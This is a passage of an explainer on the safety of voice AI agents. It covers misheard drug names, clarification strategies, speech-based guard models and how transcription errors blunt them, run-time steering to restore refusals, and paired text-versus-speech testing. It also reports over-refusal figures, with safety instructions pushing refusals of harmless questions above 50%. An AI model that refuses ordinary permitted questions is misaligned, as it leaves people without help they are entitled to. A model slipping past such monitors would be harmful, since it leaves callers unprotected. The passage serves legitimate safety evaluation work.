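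If a pharmacy decides that ordering the wrong strength of warfarin is as bad as asking 400 unnecessary questions, even a small chance of error justifies confirming the strength. In Hippocratic AI's calls, a commercial recogniser got drug names and numbers wrong 4.2% of the time. The expected harm of not asking is therefore 0.042 × 400 = 16.8 unnecessary questions, more than the one question needed to confirm. The company's own recogniser was wrong 0.5% of the time, which gives 2, so the agent should still ask. Playing the wrong song might be only as bad as asking 3 unnecessary questions. A 20% chance of error then gives 0.6, which is less than one question, so the agent should play its best guess.

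The rule assumes that asking always exposes the mistake. If asking works only a fraction d of the time, the benefit shrinks to d × p × H. The wording of the question affects d. A distracted caller may say yes to "Was that 5 milligrams?", but has to say the number again to answer "What strength are your tablets?"

### Finding the doubtful words

A developer can estimate p from the recogniser's confidence score, which is based on the probabilities it gave to the candidate words. Many recognisers can also supply alternative transcripts. *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024) lists three candidates for one command, "turn it up a bit", "turn it up a bet" and "term it up a pit", each with its own score. If such a list contained both "hydroxyzine" and "hydralazine", the language model would have a reason to ask which drug the caller meant.

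Confidence scores miss many errors. A word that the recogniser leaves out, such as the "don't" in "I don't see that rash", has no score. Recognisers can also give high scores to errors on unfamiliar words and accents. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a standard confidence measure on clear recordings of financial calls. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct words, it caught only 23.7% of the wrong ones. A detector that they trained on the recogniser's internal signals caught 58.0% at the same rate of false alarms. It also did better on three of four datasets unlike its training data.

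*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) cites research suggesting that speech recognition confidence scores become less reliable as recognition gets worse, which is when an agent most needs them. According to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), the scores also vary with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the recogniser. A confidence threshold that works for calm test recordings may therefore fail with a frightened caller.

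Peng and colleagues' system asks different questions depending on the likely cause of an error. If noise is the problem, it asks the user to repeat the words or find a quieter place. If the recording is clear but the word is unfamiliar, it may ask for the spelling. After up to three rounds of questions, the word error rate fell from 17.6% to 12.1% on noisy financial speech and from 6.1% to 4.7% on Indian-accented English.

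Clarification also improved the agent's answers. On one set of requests, an automated judge rated them 86.0 out of 100 with clean audio, 75.3 with distorted audio and 82.7 after clarification. But the user was a language model replying in a clean synthetic voice. When the replies imitated the original speakers' Indian accents, the word error rate fell only to 5.2%. On clearly read speech, asking for clarification had no significant advantage over having a language model correct the transcript from the list of alternatives.

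*Ask, Don't Guess* describes a system, PARDON, that comes closer to the rule above. PARDON estimates how many word errors a repetition would fix and weighs that number against a penalty for each interruption and each repeated word. It then asks only about the doubtful stretch, quoting the words on either side. In meeting recordings made with distant microphones, PARDON removed 16% of the word errors when the simulated reply came from a microphone close to the speaker.

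Correcting the same transcripts from five alternatives, without asking any questions, removed 6% of the errors. Even a perfect choice among the five would have removed only 28%, because the right words were often missing from all five. But PARDON's result required the equivalent of about six interruptions a minute, which few callers would accept. The recordings were difficult, with about 30% of the words transcribed wrongly, and PARDON weights every word equally. An agent that gave more weight to doses, durations and negations could ask far fewer questions. The paper also warns that people whose accents are rare in the training data may face more interruptions.

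### Repeating the question and adding a disclaimer

An agent can also repeat the whole question before answering, so that the user can notice a misunderstanding. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) tested this with 32 native English speakers. Each participant read four questions about medicines to simulated voice agents controlled by a researcher. According to clinicians, acting on any of the four answers could have caused harm.

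Before answering, each agent repeated the question either accurately or with mistakes based on those Siri made in an earlier study. One question was about taking ginseng with Coumadin, a brand of warfarin. In the garbled version, "Coumadin" became "Cumberland" and "ginseng" became "Jensen". In half of the trials, the agent ended with a disclaimer that its information was no substitute for a doctor's advice.

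Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 trials after an accurate repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. The garbling therefore made some people more cautious, but in a third of those trials they would still have acted on an answer to a question the agent had plainly misunderstood. Accurate repetition also had a drawback, because participants took it as a sign that the answer was right. One said, "The trust comes right there."

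The evidence for repeating the question is weaker than it looks. Every agent repeated it in some form, so the experiment can't show whether this is safer than answering straight away. Bickmore and colleagues report p = 0.04 for the difference, but their test statistic (χ² = 3.1 with one degree of freedom) gives about 0.08 in the usual two-sided test. The mistakes in the experiment were also much more obvious than a slip such as "two days" for "two hours", which a tired or worried caller might not notice.

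The disclaimer had a clearer effect. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 trials with it and 4 of 64 without it. But several complained it made the reply longer or more confusing, and some said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. In a real conversation, a disclaimer at the end is also easy to interrupt. Bickmore and colleagues recommend using disclaimers only when someone wants medical advice they could act on, but always repeating the question. Repeating only the details that matter, such as "For pain that started two days ago", would take about three seconds.

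### One set of rules for both interfaces

If an operator maintains separate rules for chats and calls, someone may update one set and forget the other. Keeping a single set on a server prevents this. *Design, Development, and Evaluation of Multimodal Conversational Agents for Health Data Registration* (Roman, Zanatta and colleagues, 2026) describes a text agent and a voice agent for people who record their blood pressure at home. Both write to the same records through the same server, and both reject a systolic (upper) reading outside 70 to 250 mmHg or a diastolic (lower) reading outside 30 to 140. The text agent abandons an entry after three invalid values for the same reading.

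The voice agent reads the values back and saves them only after the user confirms them. The text agent doesn't need this step because the user can see the values. The extra step is meant to make the voice agent as likely as the text agent to record the right reading.

Range checks can't catch a plausible mistake. If someone says "150" and the recogniser writes "115", both are valid, so only the read-back can expose the error. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that the system will still store a wrong number if the user confirms it. They tested the voice agent, the text agent and an ordinary app with 18 people, six for each. Three of the six voice users hesitated or had difficulty, compared with one of the six text users, but some voice users said it helped to be able to verify the data. The study describes how to build the safeguard, but the researchers didn't count wrong entries, so it can't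 tell us how many errors the safeguard prevents.

A shared rule can also fail more often in speech because it depends on a less reliable input. Suppose a pharmacy's rule displays or speaks a warning whenever a customer mentions both warfarin and ibuprofen. In a chat with no spelling mistakes, it works every time. In a call, the recogniser has to get both names right. If it does so 95.8% of the time for each, and the errors are independent, the chance that the rule works is:

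0.958 × 0.958 ≈ 0.918

The same rule would then miss the combination in about eight calls out of 100. With a recogniser that was right 99.5% of the time, it would miss about one.

Operators can reduce this problem by applying rules to confirmed facts instead of raw words. A clinic's agent could record "onset: two hours ago" and confirm it with the caller before the routing program uses it. Checking claims against the transcript, as Jiang and colleagues did, would not catch a misheard duration.

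The agent also learns some facts differently in text and in speech. When applying a rule about children and power tools, it might rely on a typed "I'm 9" in a chat and on a young-sounding voice in a call. In the call, it could ask the user's age before taking firmer action.

The reply needs the same care. If a rule requires every answer about paracetamol to include the minimum time between doses, the operator has to apply that rule to the shortened spoken version and check that the user did not interrupt before hearing the minimum time.

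### Guard models for speech

Rules in code can catch only what their developers anticipated. A guard model can assess requests and replies more flexibly, and a developer can give it the transcript, the audio or both. Guard models made for text can check the transcript, but fewer developers have built or tested ones that use audio.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) compared these options. They took 100 harmless synthetic conversations in English, each with three to ten turns. For every turn, GPT-4o wrote harmful replacements in eight categories, including harassment, deception and self-harm, at five levels of severity. A speech synthesiser voiced the new turns. The resulting 24,000 conversations each had one harmful turn.

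In a sample of 100 of these conversations, five human raters recognised 97% as unsafe on average. They also marked 15% of 60 unaltered conversations as unsafe, perhaps because they were looking for problems.

Six audio models and one text model, Llama 3.1, rated the safety of whole conversations from 0 to 1. To measure sensitivity, Ivry and Watanabe calculated how far the average rating dropped at each level of severity and took the smallest drop:

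Sensitivity = min(s₀ − sᵢ), for i = 1 to 5

Here s₀ is the average rating of the original conversations and sᵢ is the average at severity i. A guard model that gave harmless and harmful conversations the same ratings would have a sensitivity of zero. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 and for the best input of three audio models.

| Model | Input | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Correct transcript | 0.457 |
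| Llama 3.1 | Transcript from Whisper large | 0.282 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio and correct transcript | 0.280 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio and correct transcript | 0.231 |
| MERaLiON | Audio only | 0.230 |

With perfect transcripts, the text model was far more sensitive than any of these audio models. With Whisper's transcripts, it lost more than a third of its sensitivity, even though Whisper mistranscribed only 1.95% of the words in the harmful turns. A smaller version of Whisper made more than twice as many errors (5.27%) but left the text model about as sensitive as the larger version did (0.288). Ivry and Watanabe suggest that only a few words in a conversation reveal the harm, so which words are wrong matters more than how many. Whisper also made nearly twice as many errors in turns about self-harm as in hateful ones, a concern for anyone who runs a crisis line.

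Giving a model the audio as well as the transcript did not always help. It barely changed the sensitivity of Qwen2-Audio (0.229 with the transcript alone) or Audio Flamingo 3. In their conference slides, Ivry and Watanabe conclude that text can dominate a model's judgement even when audio is available. Adding the audio did help Qwen2-Audio rank harm by severity, raising the share of pairs of severity levels it put in the right order from 67% to 80%.

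No model was best on every measure. Llama 3.1 was the most sensitive, but its ratings depended heavily on whether the harmful turn came first or last in the conversation. Qwen2-Audio was much steadier when it used only the transcript, but also much less sensitive. Changing the instructions could shift a model's sensitivity by as much as 0.4, more than most of the differences between models. An operator therefore has to test a guard model with the instructions and speech recogniser it will actually use.

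The share of harmful conversations that a guard model would catch depends on the rating at which it raises an alarm, as well as on its sensitivity. The mildest level included barely noticeable negativity, much of which a guard model could reasonably ignore. The plain-language summary of *LALM-as-a-Judge* accordingly warns that small transcription errors can make judges miss "milder problems". The models also rated finished conversations, whereas a guard model on a live call has to decide before the conversation ends.

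### Checking a reply while the user hears it

A text app can briefly delay a reply to check all of it before displaying it. Many voice agents start speaking before they have finished writing the reply, so a guard model can't check all of it first.

In a cascade, this problem mostly affects the first sentence. People speak about 150 words a minute, so a 100-word reply lasts 40 seconds. A language model that writes 50 words a second would finish writing that reply in two seconds. The guard model can therefore check the rest of the reply while the user listens to the beginning. To protect the first sentence as well, the developer can accept a short delay or have the agent start with a harmless phrase, such as "Let me check that for you."

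A full-duplex model that generates sound only as it speaks has no such head start, so a guard model can react only to words the user is already hearing. If the guard model takes two seconds to detect a problem and stop the voice, the user will hear about five more words.

Stopping a reply partway can also make it more dangerous. Suppose the agent starts to say, "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin only if your doctor has agreed to it." A guard model that judged only the first six words would flag bad advice. If it then stopped the voice, the user would hear that they can combine the drugs but not that they need their doctor's agreement. An interruption therefore needs to be followed by a correction. GPT-Live can play a spoken safety message when its automated checks find a problem, which makes such a correction possible. There appear to be no published measurements of how much unsafe speech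 users hear before a system like this intervenes.

### Training on matched text and speech

These safeguards work around a model that responds differently to speech. Developers can also try to remove the difference by training the model on matched text and speech. They take a written request with a good response, record or synthesise the request, and train the model to respond equally well to both. They can also penalise disagreement directly:

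Loss = L(text) + L(speech) + λD

The two L terms measure how far the model's responses to the typed and spoken requests are from the good response. D measures how much the model's predictions for the two requests differ, and λ sets the weight given to that difference.

The training examples need to include harmless requests that seem dangerous, or the model may learn to refuse anything similar. When the speaker's voice should change the answer, the matching text has to state what the voice conveys, for example that the speaker is a child.

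Roh and colleagues found that further training on harmless spoken questions alone could weaken refusals, which is a good reason to include safety examples in audio. But there is little evidence on how many examples a model needs. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen2-Audio on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, using an existing safety method for audio models. The share of harmful spoken requests it answered hardly changed, from 51.6% to 52.4%. The method's inventors had used 2,100 examples, so the result mainly suggests that 100 pairs are too few. The experiment also did not test matched text and speech.

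### Adjusting the model at run time

Lin, Li and colleagues propose SARSteer, a method that changes a model's internal vectors while it answers and requires no retraining. They developed it with pairs of spoken questions that sound alike but differ in intent, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one.

They first gave the model 100 harmful spoken questions, with and without the written sentence "I cannot assist with that." The average difference between the model's internal vectors in the two conditions, v, represents a shift towards refusing. Adding v to every request would also make the model refuse harmless ones, so they identified the ten main directions in which its vectors for harmless questions varied. They then removed the part of v that lay along those directions and added a small amount of the remainder during each reply:

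h′ = h + α(v − UUᵀv)

Here h is the original vector, the columns of U are the ten directions, and α is 0.1.

On 250 pairs of questions not used to develop the method, SARSteer reduced the share of harmful spoken questions that Qwen2-Audio answered from 51.6% to 10.8%. This is close to the rate for Qwen2, a related text model, which answered 10.0% of such questions when they were typed, though the two models may not have refused the same questions.

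Written safety instructions were much less selective. One set reduced harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio almost as much, to 12.0%, but raised refusals of harmless questions from 21.6% to 63.6%. AOR-Bench found a similar trade-off when its instructions told models to prioritise safety. Lin, Li and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a balanced refusal rate:

Balanced refusal rate = (T + 1 − O) / 2

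T is the share of harmful questions that the model refuses, and O is the share of harmless questions that it refuses. For Qwen2-Audio, SARSteer raised this rate from 70% to 80%, while the safety instructions lowered it to 63%.

The gains were smaller in three newer models. The table compares SARSteer with another set of safety instructions, called AdaShield.

| Model | Harmful answers: unchanged | SARSteer | AdaShield | Harmless refused: unchanged | SARSteer | AdaShield |
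|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 42.0% | 31.2% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0% | 30.0% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 54.0% |

SARSteer caused almost no over-refusal, but Voxtral Mini still answered 30% of the harmful questions. The balanced refusal rate fell slightly in Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral Mini. That rate depends on finding phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the reply, whereas a language model judged which answers were harmful, so the two measures can disagree. Human reviewers agreed with this judge on 91% of a sample of 500 responses. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge had marked a refusal followed by a harmless explanation as unsafe, so the true rates of harmful answers are probably somewhat lower than reported.

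Lin, Li and colleagues derived v from a written sentence because two methods based on the difference between spoken requests had made Qwen2-Audio answer more harmful questions. They conclude that the model's representations of speech are unsuitable for this kind of adjustment. However, one of those methods shifted harmful requests towards harmless ones, which could be expected to reduce refusals in text as well, since models refuse when they detect harm. Foo and Lee also found that a signal identified from speech strongly affected refusals in Qwen2.5-Omni, so adjustments based on speech may still be possible.

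SARSteer works only for someone who can change the model's internal vectors, such as its developer or a company that runs an open model itself. A pharmacy that rents a commercial voice model can't use it. The pharmacy can write safety instructions, but it would have to check that the agent still answers harmless questions about medicines.

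## Testing spoken against written behaviour before release

A pharmacy that adds safety instructions to its voice agent, or rents a newer model for it, can't assume that callers will still get the same advice as customers who type. A paired test can check this, but if it compares only the rates of unsafe answers in text and in speech, it may miss many differences and will not show where they come from.

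### Four versions of each request

Suppose the pharmacy writes 1,000 test requests, some harmful, some harmless, and some that call for a warning or a referral to a pharmacist. People record themselves reading the requests aloud. The pharmacy then tests each request in four ways: typed, typed again in a new conversation, as a speech recogniser's transcript of the recording, and as the recording itself.

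| Comparison | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|
| Typed and typed again | Ordinary variation between two runs |
| Typed and transcript | The effect of misheard words |
| Transcript and recording | The effect of everything else in the voice product |
| Typed and recording | The total effect of speaking instead of typing |

In a cascade, the transcript and the recording should produce nearly the same answers, because the text model receives the transcript in both cases. If the answers differ substantially, the voice product probably differs from the chat app in some other way, such as a smaller model or an instruction to be brief.

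A native-audio model needs a separate recogniser to produce the transcript, and the model may not make the same mistakes as that recogniser. Comparing the answers to typed text with the answers to the recording is therefore the best way to measure how sound affects them. The transcript results show what might happen if the pharmacy switched to a cascade. Adding silent audio to the typed request, as Savoldi and colleagues did, can separate the effect of having any audio input from the effect of the spoken words.

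Reading from a script keeps the wording identical, but callers don't normally talk that way. To test natural wording, the pharmacy can describe a situation to volunteers and let them ask in their own words. Someone then transcribes each request word for word, and the agent receives the transcript and the recording separately. Any difference between the agent's responses to the original typed request and to the transcript comes from the wording.

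The model, instructions and tools should be the same in every version. If the pharmacy's phone line and chat app run on different models, the pharmacy needs two tests. One should compare the products as customers use them, and the other should use the same model in both to find the cause of any gap. Longer conversations need more control, because a different first reply can lead the user to say something different next. The ten-language study of multi-turn conversations avoided this by fixing the agent's earlier replies.

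### Equal rates with different failures

Suppose the agent gives 50 unsafe replies to the 1,000 typed requests and 50 to recordings of the same requests, but only 20 requests get an unsafe reply both times.

| | Unsafe when spoken | Safe when spoken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe when typed | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Safe when typed | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The unsafe rate is 5% in both, yet 60 requests changed verdict. The standard paired test for results like these is McNemar's test, which uses only the requests that changed:

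χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of requests with an unsafe reply only when spoken, and c is the number with an unsafe reply only when typed. With 30 of each, χ² is zero, so the test gives no evidence that speech is more dangerous overall. If b had been 38 and c had been 22, χ² would be about 4.3. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so that split would be weak evidence of a real difference. When b + c is less than about 25, an exact binomial test is more reliable.

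The pharmacy can use the net difference, b − c, to see whether callers get more unsafe replies than people who type, and the number of changed verdicts, b + c, to judge how well a typed test predicts what callers will hear. If the pharmacy tested only the chat app and fixed all 50 failures, and every fix also worked in speech, callers would still get 30 unsafe replies that the typed test had missed.

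Some of the 60 changes would have happened without any speech, since a model can answer the same typed question differently on two occasions. The repeated typed requests measure this variation. Repeating the recordings as well makes it possible to separate the variation from the effect of speech. Let D be the share of requests whose verdict changes between two runs, p the chance that a given request gets an unsafe reply when typed, and q the chance when spoken. If the runs are independent, then on average:

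D(typed, spoken) − ½ [D(typed, typed) + D(spoken, spoken)] = average of (q − p)²

For example, 40 verdicts might change between the two typed runs and 44 between the two spoken ones. The average is 42, so speech would account for the other 18 of the 60 changes between typed and spoken runs. Those 18 could come from 18 requests whose verdict reverses every time, or from 72 requests whose chance of an unsafe reply moves by 50 percentage points. A single repetition gives only a rough estimate, so a developer who finds an excess should run those requests several more times.

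Published results seldom include enough detail to calculate how many decisions change between text and speech. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests with several kinds of input, reports refusal rates for 200 harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 92% in text and 93% in audio, and Qwen3-Omni refused 97% and 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore failed to refuse about 16 typed requests and 14 spoken ones. Between 2 and 30 of its decisions changed, depending on how many requests it failed to refuse in both forms. Qwen2.5-Omni refused 99% in both, so at most about four of its decisions changed.

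A model that refuses plainly harmful requests at nearly the same rate in speech and text may still handle subtler risks less well in one of them. *Safety for Whom?* tested assistants that receive video from a wearable camera along with the user's question, given as text or synthetic speech. Every model except Qwen2.5-Omni 7B showed a better overall understanding of safety when the question was text, though the difference was smaller in the commercial models.

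### The cross-modal measures of Aloufi and colleagues

Aloufi and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal 1,400 harmful prompts as text and as synthetic speech. They first used an automated judge to check whether each reply showed that the model had understood the prompt. They excluded replies that did not, because a model that misunderstands a harmful prompt may give a safe reply by accident.

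The judge then gave each remaining reply one of four labels. A refusal declines the request. A harmless response doesn't decline but gives no dangerous help, for example because it discourages the user. A risky response gives usable harmful information with warnings, and a harmful response gives it without them. Aloufi and colleagues count both risky and harmful responses as unsafe, since a warning doesn't stop anyone from using the information.

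| Model | Refusal | Harmless response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 50.0% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 46.2% | 41.9% | 11.4% |

Cross-modal safety inconsistency (CMSI) is the relative loss of safety performance when prompts change from text to audio. In one study, it was about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper gives no formula for CMSI, and their meaning depends on which rate was used to calculate it. Assume the averages in the table are for spoken prompts. If CMSI is the relative fall in refusals, Qwen2-Audio refused about 67% of the prompts in text and 46% in speech, which is a large drop. If it is the relative rise in unsafe responses, the unsafe rate rose from about 8.7% to 11.4%, less than three points. It can't be the relative fall in all safe responses, because the safe rate in text would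 then have been above 100%. The results suggest that both models were less safe with speech, but they don't establish by how much.

A relative change in totals also can't detect when failures move from one request to another. In the pharmacy example, a CMSI based on unsafe rates would be zero even though 60 verdicts changed.

A second measure, the cross-modal toxicity score, is positive when spoken prompts lead to more toxic replies and negative when typed ones do. It was negative for Qwen2-Audio, even though CMSI showed that the model was less safe with speech. The two measures can disagree because unsafe replies are not always toxic. Of Phi-4's replies about animal abuse, 18.6% were unsafe, but those had an average toxicity score of only 2.1. For hate speech, 9.4% were unsafe, with an average score of 34.5.

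All of these figures depend on the judge's reliability. One of the researchers labelled 150 responses without seeing the judge's decisions, and the two agreed 85% of the time. But that average includes easier tasks, such as deciding whether the model had understood the prompt, where they agreed on 96%. On the four safety labels, they agreed on only 68% of 50 responses. Some of these disagreements may have been between a refusal and a harmless response, which would not affect the unsafe rate. Even so, the small gap between 9.9% and 11.4% is poor evidence that Phi-4 is the safer model.

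### When a test gives the wrong impression

In the child abuse category, the published percentages imply that 12 of the 100 prompts were left out as misunderstood for Phi-4 and 11 for Qwen2-Audio. Leaving out misunderstood prompts makes sense when measuring refusals. But if a caller describes an overdose and the agent answers a question about something else, leaving out that call removes one of the worst failures from the results. The text and speech results are also no longer properly paired if different requests are left out of each.

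Reporting misunderstandings as a separate result avoids both problems. Savoldi and colleagues did this with their "safe by accident" class, but their check of the automated judge was weak on this point. The judge agreed closely with the human labels on whether a response was related to the request, but only 9 of the 250 responses checked were unrelated. A judge that called every response related would have been right 96% of the time.

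Most automated judges read text, because judges that listen to audio are still less accurate. Savoldi and colleagues gave theirs a Whisper transcript of the spoken part of each request. If Whisper makes a mistake, the judge assesses the reply against the wrong request. The pharmacy can avoid this by giving the judge its original script. It should also transcribe the audio the caller heard, because the text the model wrote may include warnings that an interruption cut off. A transcript may also not show that a dose was mispronounced, so a person should listen to every reply that contains a dose and a sample of the rest.

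Automated judges can also leave some responses ungraded. In Savoldi and colleagues' study, OpenAI's moderation software blocked GPT-5.5 from grading about 300 of the more than 62,000 responses, or 0.5%. The researchers read 50 of these, found them all safe and counted the whole group as safe. This is reasonable for comparing models with unsafe rates of 10% or 20%, but in a search for failures that happen once in a thousand calls, someone would have to read all 300.

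Synthetic voices are cheap and repeatable, but they can make an agent look better than it is, as they did with the small cascade that Nesterenko and colleagues tested. Synthetic accents may make an agent look worse than it is. Savoldi and colleagues note that earlier work with synthesised accents reported strong effects on safety, but they found a negligible or non-significant disadvantage for real non-native speakers of English in five of eight models.

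Real recordings of harmful requests are hard to collect and share. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed their participants and found that 61.5% were uncomfortable with releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things, and many feared being recognised. Nearly half wanted technology to disguise their voices, but tests with disguised voices may not show how a model responds to real ones. The researchers suggest that developers submit their models to a testing service that never releases the recordings, but they lacked the long-term funding to run one. A pharmacy can collect recordings more easily, because most of its test requests are ordinary questions that volunteers would not mind recording.

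Agents often fail in conditions that recordings made in a quiet room leave out. In Jiang and colleagues' study, for example, mild background noise doubled the share of unsafe notes. Testers should therefore also make noisy versions of each recording, preferably with some recorded over a real phone connection and with another person talking nearby.

A test can also measure the wrong ability, since a model may detect a cue without acting on it. In *VoxSafeBench*, GPT-4o-Audio detected other people's voices in 57.5% of recordings when asked about them directly, but seldom took them into account when replying to requests. A developer who tested only detection would greatly overestimate how well GPT-4o-Audio protects a user's privacy.

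Finally, an average can hide a serious weakness. In the study by Aloufi and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio's average unsafe rate was 11.4%, but its rates ranged from 4.6% for controversial topics to 21.4% for drug abuse. Failing to recognise a stroke may also count the same as recommending a cough sweet that doesn't work, so testers need to list the most dangerous failures in advance and count them separately.

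### What developers publish

Few developers publish results that let readers compare a model's safety in text and in speech. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed the model cards and technical reports of 38 models that accept speech and follow instructions. Only 11 models had a documented safety evaluation that named the languages tested, and three more had one that did not. Only three of the 38 had a documented safety evaluation in any language besides English: SeaLLMs-Audio, Raon Speech and Phi-4-Multimodal, which had the widest coverage with eight languages.

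Among the 11, the survey lists only SeaLLMs-Audio, DeSTA2.5 and Phi-4-Multimodal as evaluated with both text and speech. Most of the others were evaluated with speech alone, which can show whether a model answers harmful spoken requests, but not whether it would have refused the same requests in writing.

Commercial developers differ in what they disclose. The table combines OpenAI's own system cards with the survey's findings on the other companies.

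| Model | Published safety evaluation | Typed and spoken results for the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | Text and synthetic speech | Yes, as totals |
| GPT-Live-1 (OpenAI, July 2026) | Real and synthetic speech | No |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Text and images | No |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic (Amazon) | Automatic and manual tests, with no languages or input types stated | No |
| Grok Voice Agent (xAI) | None found | No |

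Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 provides no evidence about speech, even though the model accepts spoken input. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic is a voice model, so its tests may well have used speech, but the documentation doesn't make this clear. The companies may also run tests they don't publish.

OpenAI has published the most on this kind of testing. Its GPT-Live card compares GPT-Live-1 with the older Advanced Voice Mode by the share of acceptable responses each gave to difficult prompts. Some of the prompts came from real conversations that users had agreed to share, and others were synthetic.

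| Subject | Real prompts: older mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: older mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 74% | 97% | 63% | 97% |
| Self-harm | 89% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| Mental health | 90% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% | 82% | 72% | 91% |
| Personal data | 96% | 96% | 90% | 97% |

Some of the improvements are large, but the choice of prompts probably exaggerates them. OpenAI built the set of real prompts around cases that the older models had not handled ideally. A new model would tend to do better on such a set even if it had just as many failures elsewhere. OpenAI says the fall in the emotional reliance score is not statistically significant. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but a six-point drop would normally be significant with about 300, so there were probably fewer.

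It is also unclear how far the real prompts tested the model's response to sound. OpenAI says that it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's responses and evaluated them, but not whether the model received the recordings or the transcripts. OpenAI did use audio as input for the synthetic prompts, which it had converted into speech.

The 2026 card is less informative about whether safety behaviour is the same in text and speech than the 2024 GPT-4o card, which at least gave totals for both.

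Users also can't find equivalent figures by looking up OpenAI's text models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's system card from October, has sections on health advice, hallucinations and the treatment of users under 18. But the GPT-Live card doesn't report the accuracy of health advice, and its mental health score comes from a test of disallowed content. Users therefore can't learn from these documents whether ChatGPT's spoken answer to a question about mixing medicines is as reliable as a typed one.

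The results also apply to a particular combination of models. OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 with the text model that supports it in ChatGPT, so a pharmacy that pairs GPT-Live-1 with a cheaper text model can't rely on the scores in the card. The July scores are for GPT-Live-1. OpenAI has since released GPT-Live-1.1, and *Deployment safety*, its index of system cards, lists a separate card for that version.

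### Failures that a good average cannot offset

Once the pharmacy has its results, it has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use. If it combines everything into a single score and sets a minimum, an agent that misses emergencies could still pass by doing very well on routine questions.

Hussein proposes a different approach for health agents that people mainly talk to. Before testing, the developer states exactly what the agent is for, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. The agent then needs adequate evidence in each of six areas:

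- recognising speech that matters clinically
- preserving what the patient meant
- giving advice that fits local clinical practice
- recognising danger and reaching a human who can help
- making sure the patient understands the spoken advice and can act on it
- governance, which applies to all the others.

Hussein calls the requirements "non-compensatory safety gates", meaning that a strong result in one area can't make up for a failure in another. If s is the agent's score in an area and t the minimum for that area, the rule is:

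Release only if s₁ ≥ t₁, s₂ ≥ t₂, …, s₆ ≥ t₆

An agent that scored 99 in five areas and 70 in recognising danger would average about 94. It would pass if the only requirement was an average of 90, but fail if recognising danger had its own minimum of 95. These numbers are illustrative, because Hussein deliberately sets no universal thresholds. The paper's hypothetical case is an agent that follows up with patients in Somali after surgery. It performs well on average but misses a warning sign, which could be enough to prevent its release.

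The proposal would check things that a comparison of refusal rates leaves out, especially whether the patient understood the advice. But it is untested, as Hussein acknowledges. Nobody has shown that these are the right six areas, that a clinic could afford to test them all, or that patients would be better off.

The value of each release gate would depend on the number of tests it requires. If critical failures occur at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. An agent that handles 1,000 simulated emergencies without a critical failure could still fail in as many as 3 in 1,000. On a phone line that receives 10,000 emergency calls a year, that would be 30 people. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

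Blocking release after a single critical failure would also give developers a reason to test less, since a longer test is more likely to find one. Fixing the number of tests in advance would prevent this. Deciding what failure rate is acceptable is harder. Text agents, nurses on busy lines and patients searching the web also miss warning signs, so a standard strict enough to exclude every voice agent could leave some callers with a worse alternative. The case for a strict standard is stronger where a nurse is available to take the call.

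*How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* recommends requiring stronger evidence for riskier agents. An agent that recommends treatment would need randomised trials, while usability tests and studies in ordinary practice may be enough for one that handles administration or general health education. The article also calls for simulations before release and monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can catch failures too rare to show up in a test of a few thousand calls, but only after a patient has received bad advice.

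The paired test needs repeating whenever the model changes. GPT-Live-1 became available to outside developers on September 10, 2026, and GPT-Live-1.1 followed about ten weeks later. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says the newer model recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. Both changes could make a pharmacy's agent safer, but they could also alter answers the pharmacy had already checked.
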